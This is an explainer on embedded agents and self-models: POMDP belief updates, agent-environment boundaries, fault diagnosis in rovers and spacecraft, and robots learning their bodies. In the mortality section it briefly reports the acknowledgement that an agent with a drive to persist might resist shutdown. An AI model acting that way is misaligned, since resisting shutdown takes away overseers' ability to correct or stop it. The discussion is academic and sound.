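# Self-modelling by embedded agents under partial observability

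## The agent, its environment and what it cannot see

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything else. Theories of decision-making mostly concern what an agent can find out about its environment and how it should then act. An agent that runs on real hardware also has facts about itself to find out. A wheel can seize, an arm can be shorter than the length set in the control software, and a computer's waste heat can warm the room whose temperature the computer is measuring. A *self-model* is the part of an agent's model that represents its own hardware, body, future actions or effects.

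### Acting on partial observations

The standard mathematical account of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers worked out the theory, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for artificial intelligence. The paper's motivating example is a robot that has a map of an office building but does not know where it is on the map. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor.

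A POMDP consists of six items, written (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states, the different ways the world can be.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the transition function: the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the observation function: the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

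"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the world came to be in that state. The agent never receives the state itself, only an observation that depends on it. So it keeps a *belief state* b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state. After it takes action a and observes o, it computes a new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

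The formula is easiest to read from the right of the numerator. b(s) is the probability the agent gave to state s before it acted, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moved the world from s to s′. Summing their product over all s gives the predicted probability of s′ before the agent observes o. O(s′, a, o) weights this prediction by how well the observation fits s′. The denominator is the overall probability of observing o, which is the same for every s′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

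Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal square, but the other three look alike. The commands EAST and WEST each work with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the robot the opposite way. If a move would take the robot into an end wall, it stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, commands EAST and does not see the goal. The probability that it started on square 4 and stayed there against the wall is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. The probability that it moved from square 1 to square 2 is also 0.30. The probability that it is on square 1 is about 0.07, because it can only be there if the command failed. The remaining third belongs to the goal square, which the observation rules out. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 2/3, gives beliefs of 0.10,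 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for squares 1 to 4. If the robot commands EAST again and still does not see the goal, the beliefs become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

A belief computed in this way is all the agent needs to remember, because no further detail of its past would improve its estimate of the present state or raise its expected reward. The *policy*, the rule that picks the next action, can therefore take the belief as its only input. The formalism does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and any action may do both.

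### What the six items leave out

Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which computes the update, and a policy. The six items include neither of these, nor the memory that stores b, nor the processor that does the multiplication. Because none of these is on the four squares, nothing that happens there can overwrite the 0.74, slow down the sum or change which action follows from which belief. The agent and the world interact only through the agent's observations and actions.

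The POMDP formalism has no term for damage to the agent's state estimator. This omission does no harm in "Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains", which looks for the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". The paper solves a POMDP by treating beliefs as states and giving each belief the reward that the agent expects under it. It notes that the agent then seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, and answers that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities because the estimator comes from a correct model. That answer would fail if the estimator were damaged.

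The same omission is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) uses the term "environment spotlight" for researchers' tendency to model environments rather than agents.

### Hidden from the agent, or missing from its model

An agent can be ignorant of a fact in two ways. The fact may be *hidden but in the state*, like the robot's position, in which case the agent assigns it a probability that observations can raise or lower. Or the fact may be *missing from the model*, in which case the agent has no probability to update.

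The four-square example shows how much these differ when the robot has a fault that the original example does not include. Suppose that its motor is dead and it is in square 1. It commands EAST five times and never sees the goal, so the update rule gives it a 97 per cent belief that it is in square 4, at the other end of the row. It then commands WEST, which should bring it from square 4 to the goal, but it still does not see the goal. Because its four states describe only positions, it can explain this only by slips of a working motor, and its belief that it is in square 4 is still 81 per cent.

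We can double the number of states, so that each one records both a square and whether the motor works, and give a dead motor a prior probability of 0.1. With the same commands and observations as before, the probability of a dead motor rises to 0.35 after the five EASTs and 0.82 after the one WEST. The robot can now infer with the same sensors that its motor is probably dead, because its model includes that possibility. With the original four states, no amount of evidence could have led it to that conclusion, because the update only redistributes probability among the states in the model.

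The four-state robot's hypotheses lack what statisticians and game theorists call a *grain of truth*, because the robot gives zero probability to the process that generates its experience. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the consequences. Such an agent can still predict its observations nearly as well as its best hypothesis does, and the shortfall never exceeds a limit set by that hypothesis's prior probability. But its estimates of hidden variables have no such guarantee and may be badly wrong. Its stated probabilities may also be poorly calibrated, and its beliefs may oscillate for ever. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the right model of its own motor.

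### Hardware, body and effects

The standard textbook of reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), puts most of a robot outside the agent. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors to the environment, along with an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, and the agent may still know a great deal about what lies beyond it.

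Under that rule, hardware is an ordinary part of the state. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery, and it chooses between searching, waiting for someone to bring a can and, when the battery is low, going back to recharge. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The state in this model describes only the agent's own hardware. The robot can read its charge directly. If it had to infer the charge from its falling speed, the charge would be a hidden state, like the dead motor. The exception is the processor and memory that run the estimator and the policy. The model has no state for a fault in them unless a designer adds one.

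The agent's body (its shape, mass and joints) usually has no variable of its own. Its effects are included in the transition function T and the observation function O. A longer arm changes where a given motor command puts the gripper, and a tilted camera changes what the robot observes from the same spot. When the designer fixes T and O in advance, the agent has nothing to learn about its body. To make the body something the agent can learn, the designer must either add a hidden state variable that never changes, such as the length of a limb, or have the agent estimate T and O from experience.

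T also includes the effects of the actions in A. But an agent has other effects, such as the heat its processor gives off while computing which action to take, whichever action it chooses. T does not take this computation as an input, so the designer can only include an average amount of heating in the environment's own behaviour or leave the heating out. Either way, the agent cannot learn from the model that its computation warms the room.

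### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this arrangement with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. A second character, Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence.

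Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. Their formal example is AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter. Agents like Emmy are *embedded* and differ from Alexei in four ways.

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. A POMDP has two, in the fixed sets Ω and A.
- They are smaller than their environment. A POMDP agent's belief has an entry for every state of the world, which Emmy has no room for; as MIRI notes in passing, an exact model of her world would have to contain all of her as well.
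- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. In a POMDP the estimator and the policy are not things that an action can alter.
- They consist of the same kinds of parts as their environment. Whatever can happen to a wheel can happen to Emmy's memory.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the four are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. An environment much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers.

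Even the idea of a choice is harder to define for Emmy. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can compare the results of different presses and pick the best. Emmy has no such function, because her action is itself a fact about the world that contains her, and she will take only one.

Demski and Garrabrant informally survey unsolved problems and do not offer a finished theory of Emmy to replace the POMDP. Engineers already use POMDPs without such a theory. Every robot that runs a POMDP planner is an embedded agent with a dualistic model, but the mismatch does little harm as long as the chip works, the designer has listed the right states, and the side effects of computing are small.

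### Drawing the line

How much of the agent a model leaves out depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment, and the same system can be divided in several ways. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns video games from the screen. Programmers commonly shrink the picture before passing it to the program's neural network, and this shrinking can count as the agent's first step or the environment's last. The program runs identically either way, but its optimal value function, which gives the best long-run reward obtainable after each action in each state, generally differs. This is because the states are full pictures if the shrinking belongs to the agent, and shrunken pictures if it belongs to the environment.

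Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and a single available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner's only predictor outputs 0.5 for both. If the boundary between agent and environment is redrawn so that the two situations look the same, they become one situation with a coin-flip reward. The learner cannot tell these two descriptions apart, yet a standard theorem about its performance guarantees a value of 0.5 under the coin-flip description and only −0.5 under the other. Redrawing the boundary also removes information from the model, which now treats the difference between the two situations as chance.

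In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) combine Jiang's result with a 2020 essay by the computer scientist Anna Harutyunyan, and conclude that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. As Harutyunyan observes, one can reasonably count the stick as part of the agent or part of its environment. They say their argument is philosophical and still needs a formal proof, though Jiang's examples already establish the narrower point about value functions.

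*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) considers a game with several learners and treats all but one of them as part of the environment, by averaging the transition function T and the reward function R over what the others would do in each state. While the others keep their policies fixed, this makes no difference to the remaining agent's experience. Once they learn, its environment changes from one episode to the next, even though the rules of the full game stay the same.

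In Sutton and Barto's account, a modeller fixes the boundary between agent and environment by choosing particular states, actions and rewards. The modeller can move this boundary inwards but cannot remove it, because even if the states include the memory chip, the agent still needs memory to hold its belief about the chip.

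## A rover that infers its own faults

The four-square robot could infer that its motor was dead once its hidden state included that possibility. The rover in this section makes the same kind of inference. The example and its numbers are invented. The rover's motor is either healthy or weak, and the designer gives a weak motor a prior probability of 0.1. After each "drive" command, the rover's camera reports either movement or no movement. The probability of a no-movement report is 0.1 if the motor is healthy and 0.7 if it is weak. The motor's condition never changes, and the reports are independent of one another given that condition.

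Because the condition stays fixed, the belief update only has to weight each prior probability by the probability of the report. After one report of no movement, it gives

$$\Pr(\text{weak}\mid\text{no movement})=\frac{0.1\times 0.7}{0.1\times 0.7+0.9\times 0.1}=0.4375$$

A second report of no movement raises the probability that the motor is weak to 0.845. This is easier to calculate with odds, which start at 1 to 9. A no-movement report is seven times as likely with a weak motor as with a healthy one, so each such report multiplies the odds by seven, giving 7 to 9 after the first and 49 to 9 after the second. A report of movement divides the odds by three, because its probability is 0.3 with a weak motor and 0.9 with a healthy one.

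### Two faults that driving cannot separate

Suppose the prior of 0.1 covers two possible faults, a weak motor with probability 0.06 and a faulty camera with probability 0.04. With either fault, the probability of a no-movement report is 0.7. Each drive therefore multiplies both probabilities by the same number, and their ratio is still 3:2 after a thousand drives. The rover can become almost certain that it has a fault, but its estimate of which part is at fault is still the designer's original guess.

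A different action can separate the two. Suppose the rover can switch on a small lamp in front of its camera. A faulty camera misses the lamp with probability 0.7 and a sound one with probability 0.1, whatever the state of the motor. One miss changes the ratio from 3:2 to 3:14.

| What the rover has observed | Healthy | Weak motor | Faulty camera | Motor : camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 3:2 |
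| Two no-movement reports | 0.155 | 0.507 | 0.338 | 3:2 |
| The same, then the camera misses the lamp | 0.051 | 0.167 | 0.781 | 3:14 |
| The same, but the camera sees the lamp | 0.200 | 0.654 | 0.145 | 9:2 |

Two hypotheses are *identifiable* if some course of action would let the agent distinguish them using its observations. A rover that can only drive cannot identify which of the two faults it has. A lamp would let it do so, because the two faults produce different readings from the rover's existing camera when the lamp is used.

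### Worlds that no agent can tell apart

The same limit holds for agents of any intelligence. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study it because a designer testing an AI system in a simulated world can save computing power by leaving out whatever the system could never detect. They define an agent's *interface* as the probabilities of all sequences of outcomes, given each sequence of actions. Outcomes can include rewards as well as observations. Many hidden mechanisms can produce the same interface.

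If two worlds W₁ and W₂ have the same interface, no experience can favour one over the other. After the agent has taken actions a and received outcomes y, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{\Pr(W_1\mid a,y)}{\Pr(W_2\mid a,y)}=\frac{\Pr(W_1)}{\Pr(W_2)}\times\frac{p_1(y\mid a)}{p_2(y\mid a)}$$

The last fraction always equals one, because equal interfaces give the outcomes equal probabilities. The ratio therefore stays at its prior value, whatever actions the agent chooses.

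The rover with two possible faults and no lamp has the same interface as the rover with one possible fault. Each of the two faults affects the reports exactly as the single "weak motor" state did, and their priors add up to the same 0.1. The one-fault rover's 0.845 might therefore equally be the probability of "a weak motor or a faulty camera". If its designer had labelled the state too narrowly, the rover could not discover this by driving.

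Rosas and colleagues also describe what an agent can learn through a given interface. They treat two histories as the same state if every future course of action has the same outcome probabilities after either one. The resulting model, the ε-transducer, is the smallest one that an agent could update from its own history and still predict perfectly. For the first rover, two histories are the same state if they contain the same number of movement reports and the same number of no-movement reports. Any agent that predicts as well as possible must eventually arrive at this model, whatever model of the world it started with.

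The argument assumes that the world affects the agent only through outcomes. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent would choose each action depends only on its history, so it cancels out of the formula. But if a weak motor drew so much current that the processor skipped steps, the rover's choices would also depend on the fault, and a record of those choices would contain evidence about the motor that the interface leaves out.

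### A fault in the memory that holds the belief

A fault can also occur in the memory cell where the rover stores its belief. After two no-movement reports, the first rover's cell holds 0.845. A burst of radiation then changes the number to 0.0845. A third no-movement report should raise the probability of a weak motor to 0.974, but the same calculation on the damaged number gives 0.39.

The update rule is valid only if b(s) is the probability of state s given everything the rover has done and observed. The damaged number is not that probability, because it comes from a physical event that neither the transition function nor the observation function describes. The rover cannot recompute the belief from its history because it discarded that history, which it did not need while the belief was intact.

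More evidence can correct some damage. The change to 0.0845 cut the odds of a weak motor by a factor of 59, and if the motor is weak, about four more drives will on average reverse the change. If the damaged cell contains zero, no amount of evidence can correct it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Damage to the stored likelihoods can be worse. If the 0.7 and the 0.1 are swapped, the rover counts every no-movement report as evidence that its motor is healthy, and its belief becomes less accurate as it keeps driving.

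Software can cause a similar loss even when the hardware works. *Belief Memory* (2026) attributes self-reinforcing errors in AI agents to memories that store a definite conclusion from incomplete observations. The rover would make this mistake if it stored "the motor is weak" instead of the probability 0.845. The paper's remedy, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a probability that it revises as observations arrive.

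Engineers have standard protections against damaged memory. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from stored data and keeps with the data. If the data change, a fresh calculation will almost always give a different number, and the rover can then load a backup copy or start again from its prior. A second processor running the same updates exposes an error when the two results differ, and a third allows a majority vote. The update rule depends on the number in the cell being the one that the last update produced, and these measures restore that condition. They do not help if the likelihoods were wrong from the start, because all three processors will then produce the same wrong answer.

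Fred Hadaegh, who supervised research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on spacecraft that diagnose themselves, told Cosmos that redundant systems make a spacecraft bigger, heavier and more expensive.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A designer could instead try to include memory faults in the model. It is easy to add a state variable for whether the memory chip is sound, like the one for the motor, and a failed checksum is an observation that gives evidence about it. But to work out how a fault has changed its belief, the rover also needs a model of what was in the cell, so the cell's contents have to be part of the state too.

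This starts a regress. If the cell holds a probability to three decimal places, it has about a thousand possible contents. The motor has two possible conditions, so together they have about 2,000 possible states, and the rover needs a new belief that covers all of them. It must store this larger belief in memory, which can also fail. If the designer adds that memory to the state, the rover needs a still larger belief, and so on without end. An engineer on Earth can reason about the rover's memory without a regress because her belief is not stored in the rover.

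Game theorists face a similar regress when players reason about one another's beliefs. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes the economist John Harsanyi's solution, which was to sum up a player's hierarchy of beliefs in a single "type". If all players know the distribution the types are drawn from, a theorist can analyse the game without writing out the hierarchy. But a machine still has to compute with these types, and many are not computable.

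*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) therefore limits the hierarchy of beliefs to a finite depth. Its interactive POMDP adds models of another agent, including that agent's beliefs, to the hidden state. In the paper's example, two players face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each can open a door or listen for growls, which correctly indicate the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. A level-0 belief covers only the tiger's position and treats the other player's actions as noise. A level-1 belief covers the tiger's position and the other player's level-0 models, and each higher level builds on the one below.

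The cut-off makes the problem finite, but a player that considers at most M models at each level must still solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs for a problem of depth l. The player may also fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) shows that even with only two levels, computable beliefs must assign zero probability to some lower-level beliefs.

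A designer could stop the rover's regress in the same way, by giving the rover one belief about the motor, a second belief about the memory cell that holds the first, and no model of the memory that holds the second. In hardware, this would be a small monitoring computer that checks the main one but that nothing else checks. The designer has to trust some part of the machine that the machine doesn't test.

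Interactive POMDPs do not provide the missing theory of memory faults. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change another's model, so an agent's beliefs change only when it updates on an observation. They assume this to preserve the agents' autonomy, but it rules out the kind of event that damaged the rover's belief. They also leave an agent's processor speed and memory to a fuller description, the "complete type", which they had not yet worked out.

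### Where working systems draw the line

*Planning for an Uncertain Future* (Ragan, 2025) develops a POMDP that diagnoses actuator and sensor failures in spacecraft. Its hidden state combines the spacecraft's physical state with a 0 or 1 for each actuator and sensor, where 1 means complete failure. The faults stay fixed during the diagnosis. For each combination of faults under consideration, the computer runs a separate Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a moving system from noisy measurements. It then weights each filter by the probability of that combination. This is the rover's calculation with more hypotheses, up to 42 in the simulations.

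The spacecraft also chooses its own tests. Its planner simulates possible futures and favours actions that should reduce uncertainty about the fault. Ragan compared these planned tests with random actions, using a score that combined the computer's confidence with the share of correct diagnoses. In the simplest system with low noise, planned tests scored about 20 per cent higher by the third step, and the gap grew with more noise. In a more complex system, a rival planner that approximated its beliefs with random samples did no better than random actions. To plan good tests, the spacecraft therefore needed accurate belief updates in its simulated futures as well.

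Tests can be dangerous or disruptive. In *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance*, Ragan, Rivière and colleagues (2024) added limits on risk and tried the method on a robotic spacecraft simulator on a collision course with a model comet. The simulator identified its fault and avoided the collision. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes satellites that keep proposing new tests until only one estimate of their condition remains, while disturbing their work as little as possible.

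Repeating a test may add nothing, because some broken sensors make the same error every time. The constructed rover learned from its second report because the errors were independent. *Weak Adaptive Submodularity and Group-Based Active Diagnosis with Applications to State Estimation* (2017) deals with aircraft electrical systems in which a faulty sensor may always give the opposite reading or always the same one. The diagnosing program opens and closes switches in the circuit so that the remaining explanations predict different readings. It aims to find the state of the circuit, so it may not distinguish between explanations that differ only in how a sensor has failed.

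Ragan's method can converge on the true fault from any prior that does not rule that fault out, but the designer must still list the possible faults. Wright and Horowitz (2016), in *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults*, avoid the need for such a list by checking each measurement against the range a working sensor would produce. In their test, the method correctly classified nearly 90 per cent of measurements as faulty or sound. It can detect a wrong reading even when nobody foresaw the fault, but it does not identify the cause.

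These systems still don't diagnose the computer that runs the diagnosis. In Ragan's thesis, the fault list covers actuators and sensors but not the processor that runs the filters and the planner. *Semantics-Aware Active Fault Detection in Status Updating Systems* (2022) has the same omission in its model of an agent that monitors a remote sensor over wireless links. The agent can send a probe, and a healthy sensor always responds with a fresh update, while a faulty one never does. The model's eight hidden states record whether the sensor and each of two links are working, but not whether the agent itself is.

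The omission matters especially for Ragan's planner, because its reward depends only on its beliefs. The reward is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible faults, so a memory error that set the probability of the wrong fault to 1 would produce the maximum reward of 1.

### Mortality and embodiment

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from a POMDP and make the agent's sensors, policy and actuators part of the environment's state. An agent is *sensitive* to a state if that state changes how any of these parts work. They also distinguish the policy's output, which they call an intention, from the action the actuators carry out. A weak motor would make the action differ from the intention. Their suggestions for simulations include sensors that wear out, random erasure of the agent's memory,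 direct damage to its policy and heat from its own computation.

Their other condition is mortality, which means that the agent can enter a terminal state that no action can get it out of, and that nobody will reset or rescue it. In many simulations, the experimenter resets the world after a terminal state and starts a new episode. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is rescued and penalized when its battery runs flat. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a mortal agent's *integrity* as its ability to avoid terminal states, and its *vulnerability* as the extent to which changes in its sensors, actuators or policy make such states more likely.

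They argue that agents under these conditions would have to model themselves and their surroundings well, would therefore cope better with unfamiliar situations, and could come to care for other agents on whom their survival depends. They present a framework but no experiments of their own, and one result they cite counts against the claim about caring. In that experiment, two agents each had to maintain themselves to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help, and helping emerged only when the agent's own drive included its partner's needs. They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown.

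An ordinary POMDP can already express much of the proposal. The constructed rover is sensitive to the condition of its motor, and a transition function can represent destruction as a state that every action leaves unchanged. But mortality limits what an agent can learn from its own experience. Each time the rover survives a steep slope, it has some evidence that steep slopes are safe. If a slope destroys it, it makes no further observations and so cannot learn that the slope was fatal. To judge which slopes are fatal, a rover has to rely on its prior, on near misses or on what happened to other rovers.

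Damage to the policy or the world model is harder to include. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an embodied agent's world model must track the condition of its sensors and actuators, the reliability of its policy and the uncertainty of its own predictions. They do not give an update rule for an agent whose world model is itself damaged, so the regress of beliefs remains. An experimenter who erases parts of a simulated agent's memory can see exactly what the agent has lost, but the agent has to find out using the memory it has left.

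## Robots that learn the shape of their bodies

The rover's designer listed its possible faults, and the rover only had to identify which one it had. Some robots start with much less information and have to learn by moving how long their limbs are, how their joints connect and where a given set of joint angles puts a hand. Such a robot estimates its transition and observation functions from experience, and these estimates form its self-model. It can use the self-model to check a movement before making it, and to detect damage when its predictions no longer match its observations.

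### A walking robot that chose its own experiments

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and no camera. Sensors on the joints confirmed that each had reached its commanded angle. All the evidence about the robot's structure came from two other sensors, which measured the tilt of its main body.

The robot began with a random action and recorded the tilt. Its computer then searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. These candidates all had eight limbs, but the limbs could connect in different ways. Once the computer had 15 candidates, it looked for the action on which their predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. The computer used the new measurement to improve the candidates, and the cycle began again. After 16 cycles, the computer used the most accurate candidate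 to design a way of walking.

The chosen actions served the same purpose as the rover's lamp. With them, the robot found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs and ended with a wrong one in the other 17. When the researchers had it take the same number of random actions instead, it found the correct arrangement in 7 or 8 runs, depending on whether it analysed the data all at once or as it went along.

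A robot that does not know its own shape cannot check its model against the correct one, but it can measure how much its candidate models disagree. Across the 30 runs, more disagreement tended to go with more error, though the correlation was only 0.43. The researchers generated 30 gaits using the best model from the run whose candidates agreed most. These gaits generally moved the real robot forwards, though not by exactly the distances the model predicted.

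Then the robot lost the lower part of one leg. It resumed the same cycle from its best model, keeping the arrangement of limbs and changing only their sizes. Its estimate of the damaged leg's true length, 9.7 cm, was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 to 5.6 cm when it acted at random. With the revised model it found a new gait and could walk forwards again. The task was easier because the revised model could represent a shorter limb, though it could not represent damage that changed how the limbs connected.

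### From the position of a gripper to a whole body

Later, at Columbia University, Lipson and Robert Kwiatkowski trained a neural network to model a robotic arm with four joints. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the university's own account, reports that the arm made about 1,000 random movements, each recorded at 100 points. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the arm to within about 4 cm. The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44 per cent of the time when it relied on the model alone. The lower figure is the better measure of the model, because corrections can make up for its errors. When the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one, the arm detected the change, retrained its model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

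A model that predicts only the gripper's position cannot help a robot keep its elbow away from a wall. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network to predict the distance from a given point in space to the robot's surface for a given set of joint angles. A distance of zero means that the point is on the surface. To plan a movement around an obstacle, the robot can compute this distance for many points on the obstacle and many positions of the arm.

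The researchers placed five depth cameras around a real robot arm, four at the sides and one above. The arm moved at random, and about every eight seconds the computer stored its joint angles with a three-dimensional scan, for a total of 7,888 pairs. The trained model was accurate to about one per cent of the arm's workspace. In a simulated test with 100 targets and a block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths that the model predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

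Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used the model to diagnose damage. A sudden rise in prediction error signalled a change. The computer then searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's present appearance and compared them with the angles it had commanded. When the researchers disconnected a motor, the inferred angle for that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles still matched the commands, which indicated that the arm's shape had changed. About 50 new scans and eight minutes of retraining updated the model. The method covered only these two kinds of change, and the researchers left combinations of the two to later work.

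Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. The fixed camera sees the arm from only one side, but when the arm rotates about its base, the picture changes just as it would if the camera moved around a stationary arm. The network uses this to work out depth. For each pixel, it estimates which points along the line of sight the arm occupies and which of those the camera can see. Training adjusts the network until the resulting silhouette matches the one in the photograph.

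Hu and colleagues tested the model on two four-joint arms, with 10,000 images for training and validation and another 2,000 for testing. The model predicted the test silhouettes better than a method that looked up the training image with the most similar joint angles. One arm used its model to trace a spiral and move around obstacles. When the researchers then gave that arm a bent link, the images no longer matched the predictions, and retraining on new images reduced the mismatch. They had no direct measurement of the real arm's three-dimensional shape, so they measured the model's accuracy by comparing flat images, which they describe as a compromise.

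### A good picture of the wrong body

That compromise matters, because a model can reproduce pictures of an arm while being wrong about how the arm moves. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, demonstrate this with a model whose parts a researcher can inspect and replace. It represents the robot's appearance as a cloud of coloured blobs and gives each joint an axis, the line about which the joint turns. If q lists the joint angles, the movement of link l from its reference position is

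$$T_l(\mathbf{q})=\prod_{j\in A(l)}\exp(\hat{\xi}_j q_j)$$

Here A(l) is the set of joints between the robot's base and link l. Each factor is the movement produced by turning joint j through the angle q_j about its axis ξ_j. Multiplying the factors in order from the base outwards gives their combined effect.

Chen and Tan estimated the axes of a simulated seven-joint arm both from images alone and by moving one joint at a time and measuring how the end of the arm moved. Two models that differed only in these axes produced almost equally accurate images, but the model with the image-based axes misplaced the end of the arm by 34.2 mm on average, compared with 2.5 mm for the model with the measured axes. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score.

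The robot could not have detected the error by consulting its own model either. With either model, the computer could find joint angles that put the simulated hand within about 0.03 mm of a target. When the real arm carried out those commands, it missed by 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and 2.3 mm with the measured ones. Good prediction is weak evidence about the joints here, as it was about the motor in the four-square example.

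Some features of a body are invisible to a camera however much the robot moves. One link of the simulated arm is almost a perfect cylinder, so it looks nearly the same when it rotates as when it stays still. The images did not show which joint moved its surface, so the researchers had to mark that part of the arm for the program.

On a real six-joint arm, the model that Chen and Tan trained estimated the position of the arm's end with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a conventional model calibrated for the same arm. When reaching for the 12 targets that both models could handle, however, the learned model missed by a median of 6.0 mm and the conventional one by 4.8 mm.

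### Finding out which body is one's own

A robot in front of a camera also has to know which object in the picture is itself. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, notes that Hu and colleagues take this for granted. They painted their robot arms black and blue, put them against a plain background and let nothing else move.

*Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how an agent can discover what its body consists of. The agent observes a number of objects, each with features such as position, rotation or brightness. It can send several control signals but does not know what they do. It has to find out which objects its signals control and what effect each signal has. The objects need not be joined together, so a body may consist of, for example, three drones and a lamp.

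The agent runs a randomised experiment, like a drug trial in which the patients are moments in time. At each step it sends one signal or none, in a random order. For each signal q and each feature of each object, it computes

$$\hat{\xi}_q=\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{t:\,D_t=q}\Delta_t-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{t:\,D_t=0}\Delta_t$$

D_t is the signal sent at step t, with 0 for no signal, and Δ_t is the change in the feature during that step. The agent sends signal q in n_q steps and no signal in n_0 steps. The estimate is the average change with the signal minus the average change without it. With random timing, a drone that drifts in the wind should drift about as much in the steps with the signal as in the steps without it.

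The agent then uses the Fisher randomisation test to decide whether the difference could be due to chance. If the signal has no effect on an object, the object would have changed in the same way even if the agent had sent the signal at other times. So the agent shuffles the labels "signal" and "no signal" among those steps, recomputes the difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

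Suppose an agent sends a signal in four of eight steps, and an object moves one centimetre at every signal and never otherwise. There are 70 ways to label four of the steps "signal" and four "no signal". Only the true labelling and its exact opposite give a difference in movement this large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But an agent that tests three signals on ten objects makes 30 tests, and some will probably pass that threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0017 here. Four steps of each kind are too few to meet this stricter threshold, but with ten of each, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

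Sun and colleagues tested the method ten times in each of nine simulated scenes, with possible disturbances from wind, other agents, failed actions and faulty sensors. The table gives the results for six of the scenes with the Bonferroni correction. Precision is the share of selected objects that belonged to the body, and recall is the share of the body that the agent found.

| Simulated body | Precision | Recall |
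|---|---|---|
| Group of lights | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Group of drones | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Group of robot dogs | 0.946 | 0.882 |
| Robotic arm | 0.650 | 0.973 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.515 | 0.560 |
| Dogs, drones and lights together | 0.588 | 0.557 |

The method worked very well for groups of similar, separate objects and much less well for the humanoid and the mixed scene. In the mixed scene, a simple baseline that selected unusually large average effects was as precise, though it found less of the body. All the scenes were simulated, and the agent received a ready-made list of objects.

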